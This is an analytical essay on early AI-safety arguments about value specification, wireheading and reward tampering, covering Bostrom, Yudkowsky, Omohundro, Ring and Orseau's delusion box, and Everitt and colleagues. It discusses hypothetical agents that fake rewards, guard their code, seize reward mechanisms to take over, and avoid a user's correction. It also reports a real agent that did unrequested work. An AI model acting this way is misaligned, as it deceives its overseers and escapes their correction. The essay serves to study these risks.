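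So the charge of inconsistency fails against the machine that Bostrom described. But Loosemore also made the stronger argument that nobody has to build that machine. Programmers could include code that checks each plan with them before the AI acts. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky had agreed that a check of this kind would be an extremely good idea, but objected that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his essay, Loosemore asked why the AI would rewire the programmers before asking whether they minded. He accused Yudkowsky of adding an unstated rule that efficiency overrides everything else.

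Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to be talking about different designs. If the AI is designed to maximise approval, manufacturing approval is an obvious move, and Yudkowsky's argument needs no special rule about efficiency. If the check is a condition that every action must meet first, including any action on the programmers, Loosemore is right that rewiring them would violate it. The hard part is then building a condition that a very capable system can't get around, and Loosemore was wrong to call that trivial.

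He also proposed an alternative architecture. The machines in the frightening scenarios, he said, store knowledge as explicit statements and calculate the utility of outcomes. In a "swarm relaxation" system, many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Goals would also depend on many weak constraints, so no single line of code could make the whole system go wrong. He said that no machine of the explicit, logical type had come close to human-level general ability, while he considered the world's roughly seven billion people to be swarm relaxation intelligences.

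This has aged fairly well as a guess about architecture. Language models are neural networks, much closer to his swarm than to a list of goal statements, and they draw on a great deal of context. But it was always a weak guarantee of good behaviour, because the seven billion include Campbell's contractors in Texarkana, who are unlikely to have thought the schools wanted pupils to memorise answers.

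### Do language models refute the early writers?

By 2023, GPT-4 answered ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Some commentators concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had been wrong about how hard it would be to teach a machine common sense. His colleagues replied that they had never predicted that a machine would fail to understand what people meant, only that it would not care.

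Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought both sides had left something out. He agreed, in a note at the top of the essay, that MIRI never expected an advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he treated specifying values as a third problem, between understanding them and caring about them. Solving it requires a function that people can consult to learn how good or bad an outcome is. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, so Barnett argued that developers could soon use a similar model as a value function about as good as an average person's judgement.

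Barnett had evidence that MIRI expected it to be hard to specify what an AI's operators want. MIRI's 2017 agenda said that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form was implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks. In a talk the same year, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was everything Mickey's objective had left out. Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

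Yudkowsky answered in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He wrote that it would obviously be false to say he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The Outcome Pump in the essay isn't an AI. The essay is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a designer has to get into an AI's goals.

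MIRI is right on the narrow historical question. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the AI may understand what people meant, and the 2017 agenda says that a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals would still need its builders to make it pursue them. A model that understands people well therefore fits one of Bostrom's premises and refutes neither text.

But Barnett is right that specification, which the early writers treated as a serious obstacle, has become much less of one. Bostrom's programmer, who had to define happiness in terms of memory registers, can now write "happiness" in a prompt. MIRI's Rob Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that language ability on the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 would come so early, for example before AI could match people at general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly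 harder than understanding a sentence in English. That was close to a forecast, and a bad one. It also affected the rest of the argument, because if machines understand ordinary language only when they are nearly beyond control, nobody has time to use that understanding to build a safe one.

How reassuring this is depends on how the value function is used. Barnett asks that it judge about as well as an ordinary person, and he thinks it unreasonable to demand much more. That seems fair for everyday questions. But if developers train another system to maximise the value function's ratings, those ratings become a proxy, with the same weakness as the reward models that language models have already exploited. A value function can correctly rate nearly every outcome people would think of and still be wrong about the unusual ones that an optimiser finds, which was the original worry about the smileys.

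Specifying human values to an AI also doesn't make it care about them, as Barnett himself said. He claimed that GPT-4 can report human values and generally follows instructions as people intend them, but not that it cares about those values.

Schneier and Raghavan say that agents can now use browsers, command lines and payment systems, and that no major benchmark measures the gap between what a user asks for and what the user reasonably means. Their most alarming cases are imagined, such as an agent that breaks into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. In their milder, real example, the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. Fable found the bug, but it also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for. This was much less harmful than flooding a room, so Barnett's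 prediction about the cauldron holds up in this example.

The proposed tests offer real temptations to cut corners, include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly, and are scored by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They would not distinguish an agent that misread its instructions from one that understood them and didn't care.

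## Which AIs did the early writers expect to wirehead?

Few of the early writers expected advanced AI in general to wirehead, though Bostrom's list of perverse instantiations includes an AI that short-circuits its own reward. Several thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work hard to avoid wireheading. Their predictions depended mainly on whether the machine's final goal was its own reward or something in the outside world.

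### A superintelligence that can rewire itself

*Superintelligences' motivation*, which Bostrom posted in January 1997, discusses a system he called autopotent, one with complete power over itself and a good general understanding of its own architecture. It might rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program. Bostrom thought it plausible that superintelligences would tend to be autopotent, either because people would allow it or because the machines would be cunning enough to get that power.

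Suppose people ask an autopotent system to solve a hard physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds. If pleasure is its final goal, it has no reason to solve the problem. It can turn the pleasure on directly, at maximum intensity and for as long as it likes, or put itself into the state it would have been in after solving the problem. But if its final goal is to solve the problem, neither method helps. Falsely believing that it had found the answer would leave the problem unsolved, and the system would know this in advance.

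Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist", and that designers should give the system external values instead. Pleasure could still play some part, for instance if those values included a rule against the system directly operating its own pleasure centre. So he predicts wireheading only for a machine built to seek its own pleasure, and he advises against building one. He doesn't explain how designers would give a machine external values, which is the harder part.

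### "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!"

Yudkowsky often met the objection that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure, because nothing else would be rational. In a subtler version, whatever code registers success becomes the system's real goal, so an AI that counts its achievements will eventually care only about the count. Yudkowsky called this the wirehead fallacy in *Creating Friendly AI* and gave several replies.

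He argued that a mind can learn from success and failure without pleasure or pain. An AI that trips on a banana peel while crossing a room can work out that distraction caused the delay, then give more weight to its existing rules of thumb about watching the floor. He also pointed out that if the counter must replace the goal, then by the same logic the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and so on without end. This shows that indicators don't automatically replace goals, but not that they never do. A miser, for example, can love money for its own sake without coming to care only about believing that he is rich.

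Yudkowsky's most important reply is that an AI judges a plan by its present goals. Suppose an AI's final goal is to cure patients. It can keep working, in which case 1,000 patients will recover, or it can set its success counter to the maximum and cure nobody. The future AI would be delighted with the full counter, but the present AI makes the choice. It counts recovered patients, so it gets 1,000 for working and 0 for changing the counter. Yudkowsky wrote that its reaction to the prospect of endless pleasure is "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!", since it sees the full counter as a sign that its goal system has broken down.

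He returned to the subject in discussing Eurisko, whose rule H59 had taken credit for other rules' discoveries. He thought Lenat's remedy, protected code, would probably work for any AI early on but not in the long term. He proposed that a young AI instead treat every change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly dangerous, and make no such change until it can predict the results. This restriction would loosen as the AI's foresight improved.

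Suppose an AI stores an estimate that one of its subgoals has a 90% chance of serving a larger goal. Changing the stored figure to 100% would give the subgoal more time and resources, leaving less for other goals, without making the subgoal any more useful. An AI with very little foresight might make the change, but one that can trace the effects on its other goals would see no reason to.

Yudkowsky expected that some machines might wirehead. His list of possible malfunctions included a "blissed-out AI" that comes to value an internal indicator instead of the thing it indicates. He argued that a mature AI would avoid this, but his argument requires the AI to have foresight and a present goal that lies outside itself. An AI whose present goal was a full counter would foresee the same future and favor it.

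### AIs bred on tests

Designers who write a goal by hand can at least try to make it an external one. Yudkowsky also considered AIs produced by selection, where someone gives cognitive tests to many variants of an AI and breeds the next generation from the highest scorers. The usual worry was that these AIs would become selfish, as animals had. He answered that if the first generation came from a friendly AI, it would already be doing its best on the tests as a way of being friendly, so selfishness would not raise its scores.

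He then relaxed the assumptions, letting goals mutate at random and pressure for efficiency remove the reasoning that led from friendliness to the test. He guessed that the result would still probably be an AI with the final goal of solving the problem before it, because that goal requires the fewest steps of reasoning.

Yudkowsky didn't recommend breeding AIs, and he was writing about evolution, not reinforcement learning. But this passage is probably the closest his document comes to present-day training, in which scores also determine which behaviour survives. He compares problem-solvers with selfish AIs and leaves out an AI whose final goal is a high score. On sound tests, that AI would give the same answers as one that wanted to solve the problems, so neither would have much selective advantage. If a test had a flaw that gave points without a solution, the AI that wanted points would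 exploit it and gain an advantage. His guess therefore depends on the quality of the tests, a condition he didn't state.

### The chess robot and its register

Omohundro made the most confident prediction that AIs would resist wireheading. He wrote in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurements from corruption.

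In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy for nothing. A self-improving AI would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as though it were maximising a single utility function. It would then write that function out explicitly and guard it, because a future version with a different function might work against its present aims.

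Omohundro's example is a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. Yampolskiy quotes a 2008 passage in which the robot imagines a version of itself that just keeps adding to the register. The robot predicts that this version will win fewer games, so it rejects the change and works hard to prevent it. The passage assumes that the robot's internal model represents "winning" and "games of chess" correctly. In the talk, Omohundro said that if the designer instead tells the robot to make the number in the register as big as possible, the robot has no need to play chess.

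Suppose the robot can win 100 games by playing, or write 1,000,000 in the register that counts its wins and win none. If it values wins, playing is worth 100 and cheating is worth 0. If it values the number in the register, playing is worth 100 and cheating is worth 1,000,000. The robot would resist changes to its goal in either case, so the drive to protect its utility function wouldn't stop it from cheating if it valued the register. Omohundro's abstract thus combines a broad claim, that AIs will protect their utility functions, with a much narrower one, that they will protect their measurements from corruption. An AI has a reason to keep its measurements accurate only if it uses them to find out about something else.

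*AI prediction case study 5*, an online assessment of the thesis, found strong evidence in the paper that a generic AI design could end up with these drives. It added that more assumptions are needed to claim that such a design very likely would. For wireheading, the most important assumption is that the designers have managed to describe what they want.

Tim Tyler argued in *The Wirehead Problem* that a superintelligence can resist wireheading only if it judges changes to its goal system by its current goals, and those goals accurately represent the state it is supposed to produce. He thought most of the difficulty was in getting the goals right. If people want a cooler planet but tell a superintelligence to minimise the readings of some thermometers, it may put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Tyler expected designs based directly on reinforcement learning to be especially vulnerable.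 He admitted that there was little experimental evidence, and no rigorous proof that real systems would keep stable goals once they could modify themselves.

### Too simple to cheat, or too clever?

Tomasik (2014) expected many agents to be either too dumb to fake their reward or smart enough to see that doing so would defeat their goals. A simple reinforcement learner might still fake its reward by accident, like a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a bulb forever, but it would generally just get stuck.

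Tomasik thought that, crudely, timing separated agents that wirehead deliberately from agents that don't. If an agent judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, it can rewrite that function to give the action the highest possible value. If it uses the function it has beforehand, it can't cheat so easily. But timing isn't enough because, as Tyler argued, a chess robot that values its register uses its existing function and cheats anyway. Tomasik's example of a wireheading agent has the goal of maximising its reported reward, so the content of the goal seems to matter more than the timing. He had also heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves, and he thought this might be more common than reasoning from first principles suggested.

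Yampolskiy disagreed with him about both simple and advanced machines. Yampolskiy wrote that the reinforcement learners of the day did wirehead, because their only goal was the reward signal. He offered little support for this, since his two historical examples of machine wireheading both came from Eurisko. He also argued against what he described as a consensus among researchers that agents able to predict the consequences of modifying themselves would avoid wireheading.

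Hibbard was part of that consensus. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard compared machines that define their goals over a model of the world to people who avoid drugs because they know that drugs distort their judgement of their goals. He conceded that the utility function of such machines has no simple mathematical expression.

Yampolskiy mainly objected that no agent can perfectly predict what a change to itself will do. Yudkowsky had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy replied that in real life, an agent that finds a pill doesn't know what the pill does. If an AI judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, it will get one in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligence would make trillions of decisions per second, he concluded that it would go astray as soon as someone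 turned it on.

Small error rates add up. If each judgement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making 100 such judgements without a mistake is about 37%, and for 500 it is less than 1%. But very few of those trillions of decisions would be about changing the reward function. An AI that knew its own error rate could also leave the function alone whenever it was unsure, as Yudkowsky's young AI does. And a mistaken change could give the AI some other strange goal instead of making it wirehead.

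Yampolskiy also suggested that an AI that fully understood its own design would realise that its overall goal was to fulfil goals, and might then switch to easier ones. This argument is weaker, because Gandhi could agree that he pursues goals without wanting to exchange his own for easier ones. Yampolskiy came close to saying this himself. He thought people use drugs partly because they have no fixed goal, and that someone with a goal they would never give up is "essentially wirehead proof".

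He concluded that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity. This means only that nobody has shown such machines to be safe, which is a much more modest claim than predicting that they will go wrong as soon as someone turns them on.

An online post, *Superintelligence and wireheading*, gives a different reason for doubt. It suggests that even an AI with a utility function about the real world may wirehead if parts of its algorithm become much more capable while the AI as a whole does not. This is a good challenge to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, who assume that the AI as a whole foresees the change and can refuse it.

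### Bostrom's second version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI with the final goal of maximising its future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A trainer can get good behaviour from this AI by rewarding that behaviour, but only until the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough power that nobody can stop it. After that, it can get the most reward by seizing the reward mechanism and holding the signal at its maximum. *Superintelligence 12* summarises the general point that people can motivate an animal to act in the world to reach some internal state, but an AI with enough access to its internal state can produce that state directly.

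In 1997, a machine needed only knowledge of itself and power over itself to wirehead. Bostrom later added power over people, presumably because a trainer who noticed the tampering could otherwise switch the machine off or repair it. A reward-driven AI might therefore behave well for a long time before wireheading.

He had also changed his mind about how bad the result would be, or at least developed the idea further. In 1997 he described a machine that lost interest in physics, while his 2014 machine is like an addict who still has to secure a supply. Holding the signal at its maximum may take very little of the machine's capacity, and it can use the rest to protect the signal by building backup systems and adding computers to search for remaining risks. A goal that looks self-limiting could therefore lead the AI to take over everything within reach.

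Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom suggested a remedy. Before building the AI, its designers would generate secret strings of numbers and give the AI the final goal of receiving them. The AI couldn't obtain the strings by tampering with itself, and the designers could quickly destroy them if it tried to seize them. The first string might be worth 99% of the greatest possible utility and the second 99% of what remained, so after two strings the AI would have 99.99% and little to gain from a long-term plot. This in effect moves the reward outside the AI, as he also advised in 1997.

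### Two incompatible predictions

| Author | Year | Kind of agent | Predicted behaviour | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligences' motivation* | 1997 | Superintelligence driven by pleasure | Turns the pleasure on and ignores its task | Full knowledge and control of itself |
| Bostrom, same post | 1997 | Superintelligence with an external goal | Keeps working on the goal | Full knowledge and control of itself |
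| Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI that judges futures by its present goals | Rejects wireheading as a malfunction | Enough foresight to see the effect on those goals |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI bred on cognitive tests | Has the final goal of solving the problem before it | Friendly ancestors and selection by test score |
| Omohundro | 2008 | Chess robot that values wins | Protects its register from corruption | A correct internal model of winning at chess |
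| Omohundro | 2008 | Chess robot that values its register | Increases the register without playing | A utility function that refers to the register |
| Yampolskiy | 2014 | Simple reinforcement learner | Wireheads | Cares only about the reward signal |
| Yampolskiy | 2014 | Rational self-improving machine | May corrupt its own reward function | Imperfect prediction of its own changes |
| Tomasik | 2014 | Simple reinforcement learner | Wireheads only by accident | No understanding of how to fake reward |
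| Tomasik | 2014 | AI with a goal about the world | Generally avoids wireheading | Judges changes by its existing beliefs and values |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | AI with the final goal of reward | Seizes the reward mechanism and expands to protect it | Nobody can stop it |

Most of these predictions are compatible because they are about different agents. They conflict only when used to predict which agent will result from training a capable system on reward.

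If the system learns to want reward, becoming more capable should make it better at taking control of the reward signal, which it should do even when this ruins the task. Tyler's and Yampolskiy's remarks about reinforcement learning suggest this outcome. If the system instead learns to want what the reward was measuring, or anything else outside itself, becoming more capable should make it more careful to keep the signal accurate. Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected this of well-designed machines, but among these texts, only Yudkowsky's passage on breeding gives a reason to think that selection by score would produce such a machine.

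An experimenter would need to separate the reward from the task to decide between the predictions. A capable system could do the task honestly for a moderate score, or write the maximum score into the record and leave the task undone. The system would have to understand that changing the record achieves nothing else. It would also have to believe that nobody could catch or stop it, because Bostrom's reward-driven AI behaves well until it believes that. And training must never have rewarded such tampering, or the system might do it out of habit.

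Under these conditions, a system whose goal is reward should change the record, while one whose goal is to complete the task should leave it alone. If the experimenter then announced that the score no longer counted, the first system should stop both tampering with the record and working on the task, while the second should keep working. Repeating the test on more capable systems would help most, because the two predictions differ on whether tampering will become more or less common as systems become more capable.

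## What does the delusion-box argument prove?

The informal predictions about wireheading depended on whether a machine's final goal was its own reward or something in the outside world. Ring and Orseau treated the question mathematically. They argued that an ideal planner that maximizes reward would fake its reward once it was confident enough that it could, and that two other ideal planners, which receive no reward, would fake their observations.

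### An agent that considers every computable world

The paper's agent is a version of AIXI in which each program's prior weight, written ρ, need not be 2⁻ⁿ. After each action and observation, the agent discards the programs that would have output a different observation and forecasts with the rest. If programs with 80% of the remaining weight output "clean floor" after the action "sweep", the agent assigns probability 0.8 to seeing a clean floor.

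A utility function *u* gives a number from 0 to 1 to each history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. A horizon function *w* sets how much each future step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest value *v*, which two equations define together:

*v*(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*), summed over every possible observation *o*

*v*(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + the highest *v*(*ha*) for any action *a*

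Here *ha* is the history plus one more action, and *hao* adds the observation that follows. An action's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories it could lead to. A history's value is its utility at this step plus the value of the best next action. Each equation uses the other, so the agent in effect evaluates every possible future up to its horizon. Ring and Orseau chose an agent that no computer can run because only such an agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

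When an agent has a delusion box, each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the outside world. Only the ordinary action reaches the outside world, so nobody there can react to what the agent does with the box.

### Four agents and one box

Ring and Orseau gave the same box to four agents that differ only in *u* and *w*.

The reward seeker's observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. It programs the box to set the reward to 1 at every step. It can leave the rest of its observations alone, so it still sees the world accurately. Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, except that the agent can still reason and perceive.

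The goal seeker can reach its goal only once. Doing so gives it a utility of 1, halved for each step of delay. Whether it counts as having reached the goal depends only on its observations. If the shortest convincing string of observations takes *k* steps to fake and the real task takes *l* steps, the agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 2^(*k* − *l*), if not before. Suppose the office robot's goal is to see a spotless floor, which takes ten steps of sweeping or three steps of faked pictures. It will fake the pictures if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

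The prediction seeker scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent makes roughly *n* mistakes while learning a world with a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The worlds that contain a box have more weight together than the true world has alone, so the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than it would learning how the rest of the world works. It then programs the box to show something predictable, such as a blank screen, and makes no more mistakes.

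The knowledge seeker's goal is to rule out as many candidate worlds as possible. The box is of little use for this because the agent wrote the box's program. All candidate worlds that contain a box therefore agree on its output, and seeing that output rules out none of them. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box, so it might still experiment with it occasionally. Their argument covers a version that already knows which world is true, and they expect a version that has to learn this to behave similarly.

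Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. But that doesn't make it useful or safe. An agent that seeks only information has no reason to do chores such as sweeping an office, and it might take the building apart to learn what is inside the walls. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that the knowledge seeker has a very specialised utility function, while designers need a remedy that works for agents with many different goals.

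The goal seeker matters most for the earlier disagreement. Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected a machine with an external goal to keep its measurements accurate. "Reach the goal" sounds external, but if the agent's utility function depends only on what it observes, its real goal is to observe certain things. So besides avoiding reward as the goal, designers have to define success by something other than the agent's observations.

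### How sure must the reward seeker be?

Let *P* be the reward seeker's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least *P*. If it works honestly, it gets *r* in a world with a box. For a world without one, Ring and Orseau allow honest work the highest possible reward, 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), and the agent prefers the box when

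*P* > *Pr* + 1 − *P*, or *P*(2 − *r*) > 1, or *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

| Average reward for honest work, *r* | Uses the box at the latest when *P* exceeds | Odds in favour of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |

The pattern arises because the agent stands to gain 1 − *r* if the box exists and to lose up to 1 if it doesn't. When honest work earns nothing, the possible gain equals the possible loss, so anything better than even odds is enough. When honest work earns 0.9, the agent is risking 1 to gain 0.1, so it needs odds better than 10 to 1. The threshold reaches certainty only when honest work earns a perfect score.

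Rewarding honest work well may not keep a reward seeker honest, because the formula gives only the latest point at which the agent will switch, and it may switch much earlier. If honest work earns *r* whether or not there is a box, the condition is *P* > *r*. But an agent with a long horizon can also try the box once and go back to work if nothing happens. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 0.9 per step, and one try shows whether there is a box. The agent loses 0.9 by trying if there is no box, but gains 100 if there is one, so it should try as soon as *P* exceeds about 0.9%.

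### Why the reward seeker guards its code

In the first half of the paper, nothing can harm the agent, so it loses nothing by using the box. The second half puts the agent's code in the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

The paper works through a special case with only two possible programs: the original reward seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original program keeps the box at 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The reward seeker therefore has the same utility as the survival agent, and because their horizons are also the same, both choose the same actions. The box needs to replace only the reward, so the agent can still watch for threats.

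This gives a mathematical basis for the machine Bostrom described three years later, which holds its reward at the maximum and spends its remaining effort protecting it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Ring and Orseau when it sets reward maximisers aside, partly because such an agent does not model itself and so can't protect its hardware. But the reward seeker in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper does take its own code into account when it plans, and protecting that code becomes what it mainly does.

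The equivalence depends on the simpleton, however. If someone replaced the agent's code with a different program that also kept the box at 1, the reward would continue and the agent would have no reason to resist. It protects its code only as far as its reward depends on it. The agent also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so if that number is small, it would ignore a distant threat. Ring and Orseau think the result applies beyond this special case, and that real reward seekers could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That is plausible, but they don't work out which circumstances count.

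The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have a harder time, because using the box replaces their view of the world and leaves them unable to see and avoid danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might find or create a safe place, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, before using the box. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, but only as a means to learning, because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything.

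### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorems" and "proofs" for more rigorous work. *Model-based Utility Functions* agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The threshold for the reward seeker holds and is easy to check by hand, but the claims about prediction and survival are less rigorously argued.

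The most important assumption is that reward is the agent's final goal, which the paper builds in by defining the reward seeker's utility as its reward. Anyone who applies the result to a trained model has to show separately that the model has this goal.

The argument also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. A real system considers only a few plans, and may never think of interfering with its own inputs, or may think of it and get it wrong. The argument doesn't estimate how good a planner has to be for the conclusion to hold, so we can't use it to predict when the problem will appear or in which models.

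Finally, the agent must already have explored enough to know about the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* says that exploration can bring the probability the agent assigns to the box arbitrarily close to 1. But an agent that plans perfectly explores only when it expects to benefit. Ring and Orseau themselves show that their survival agent can stop exploring forever. In their example, the world deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. They borrowed the proof technique from earlier work on AIXI. Similarly, a reward seeker that already receives ample reward and strongly suspects that experiments are dangerous might never discover the box.

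The delusion-box argument shows that an agent will fake its reward if it wants reward for its own sake, plans well enough, and knows of a safe way to do so.

### Learning the goal from evidence

One way to avoid the conclusion is to give the agent a goal other than reward. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that reward maximisers will often pursue goals that conflict with people's, and proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner starts out unsure which utility function it should maximise. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion, it has a probability for each candidate function and rules for updating those probabilities from its history. The proposal assumes that designers can specify what counts as evidence about the right function.

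*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and Hutter, shows that an agent can still cheat if it can choose its evidence. Its example is a chess player that thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The player could lose on purpose while rigging its sensor to report +1. It would then conclude that losing had been good all along, so it gives this plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, their version of a value learner chooses exactly as a reward seeker does.

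Under their remedy, the agent forecasts two things before each action: what its sensor will report, and what reward the outcome deserves according to its current beliefs about the goal. It may take the action only if the two forecasts match. With the sensor fixed at +1, the player is certain to see +1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves +1, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing without altering the sensor has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position, so the player tries not to lose. In a small simulation with 20 states, the ordinary reward seeker always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the new agent only states with unfalsified rewards to choose from.

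The proof assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is working properly, that the rule always permits at least one action, and that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately tampers with them. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure the first of these in general. The proof also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not a machine that runs for years. The rule still allows some tampering. In a neutral position, the player may fix its sensor at 0, though it gains nothing by doing so.

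### When some of the rewards are false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked what an agent can do if some of its rewards are wrong for any reason, including accidental faults. Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

If the errors can take any form, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For every possible world there is another in which good and bad are reversed and the errors are reversed too, so the robot receives the same rewards in both. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. The paper measures performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in. It proves that any strategy's worst-case regret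 is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

A second theorem is more damaging to value learners. It assumes that only a few states can have false rewards and that the world is otherwise easy, with no traps and plenty of good states. An agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can still lose 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states in which the reward might be false. With 100 such states, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent tries to maximize the true reward, but it cannot tell which observed rewards are false.

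The paper's first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while in another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot that showering is worthless. If at most *q* states give false readings, the agent can find the truth about any state by taking the majority reading from more than 2*q* viewpoints, or by using a single viewpoint that designers know to be safe. The second remedy, quantilisation, is to pick at random from the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the highest. If a fraction *f* of states is corrupt, the average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √*f*)², which is about 0.06 for *f* = 0.1%.

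Both remedies assume that false readings are limited, and a delusion box that works everywhere violates this assumption. Every situation then has one version with the box off and one with it on, so about half of all states are corrupt. Random choice now guarantees a loss of at most 0.91 instead of 0.06, and the majority vote fails altogether. Only the safe viewpoint still helps. The remedies are therefore much better suited to a local fault, such as a faulty shower sensor, than to a delusion box the agent can use anywhere.

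### Goals about the modelled world

Hibbard's proposal addresses the delusion box more directly. The agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard based the idea on his own motives. He cared about his dogs, believed they were resting in the kitchen although he couldn't see them, and would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they were.

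One of his two worked examples has a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent earns utility by correctly guessing the variable's next value. If it keeps watching the variable, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, so its utility averages 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it can only guess at random, and its utility averages 0.5. Overwriting them lowers its utility because that utility depends on the variable itself, not on what the agent observes.

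*Model-based Utility Functions* says this requires designers to know enough about the world to describe what they want, and the agent to match that description to something in its model. For a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to recognise both John Smith and health. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep looking. Two examples also don't prove anything about agents in general. Hibbard also proved that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, but only if its surroundings can't read or alter its program. Ring and Orseau removed that protection in the second half of their paper.

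Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, added that the agent needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. His example was that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true of gross errors, but a model could represent pistols accurately and still be vague about what makes a person healthy. Everitt and Hutter found a different gap in the argument. A utility function over states of the world can refer to the agent's own sensor, since the sensor is part of the world, and an agent with that goal would delude itself. This is a mathematical version of Omohundro's example of a chess robot that values its register.

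### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

To stop an agent from tampering with its reward function, Everitt and colleagues (2019) used an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Like the AI that Yudkowsky described, the agent judges future outcomes by its current goal, in this case its reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. But Ring and Orseau had already noted that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box, because the box changes only what the agent sees, not its reward function.

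Even when the remedy stops an agent from tampering with its reward function, it can lead the agent to avoid correction. The paper tests the remedy in a small grid world where an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reward seeker sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, doesn't tamper with the rewards, but it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

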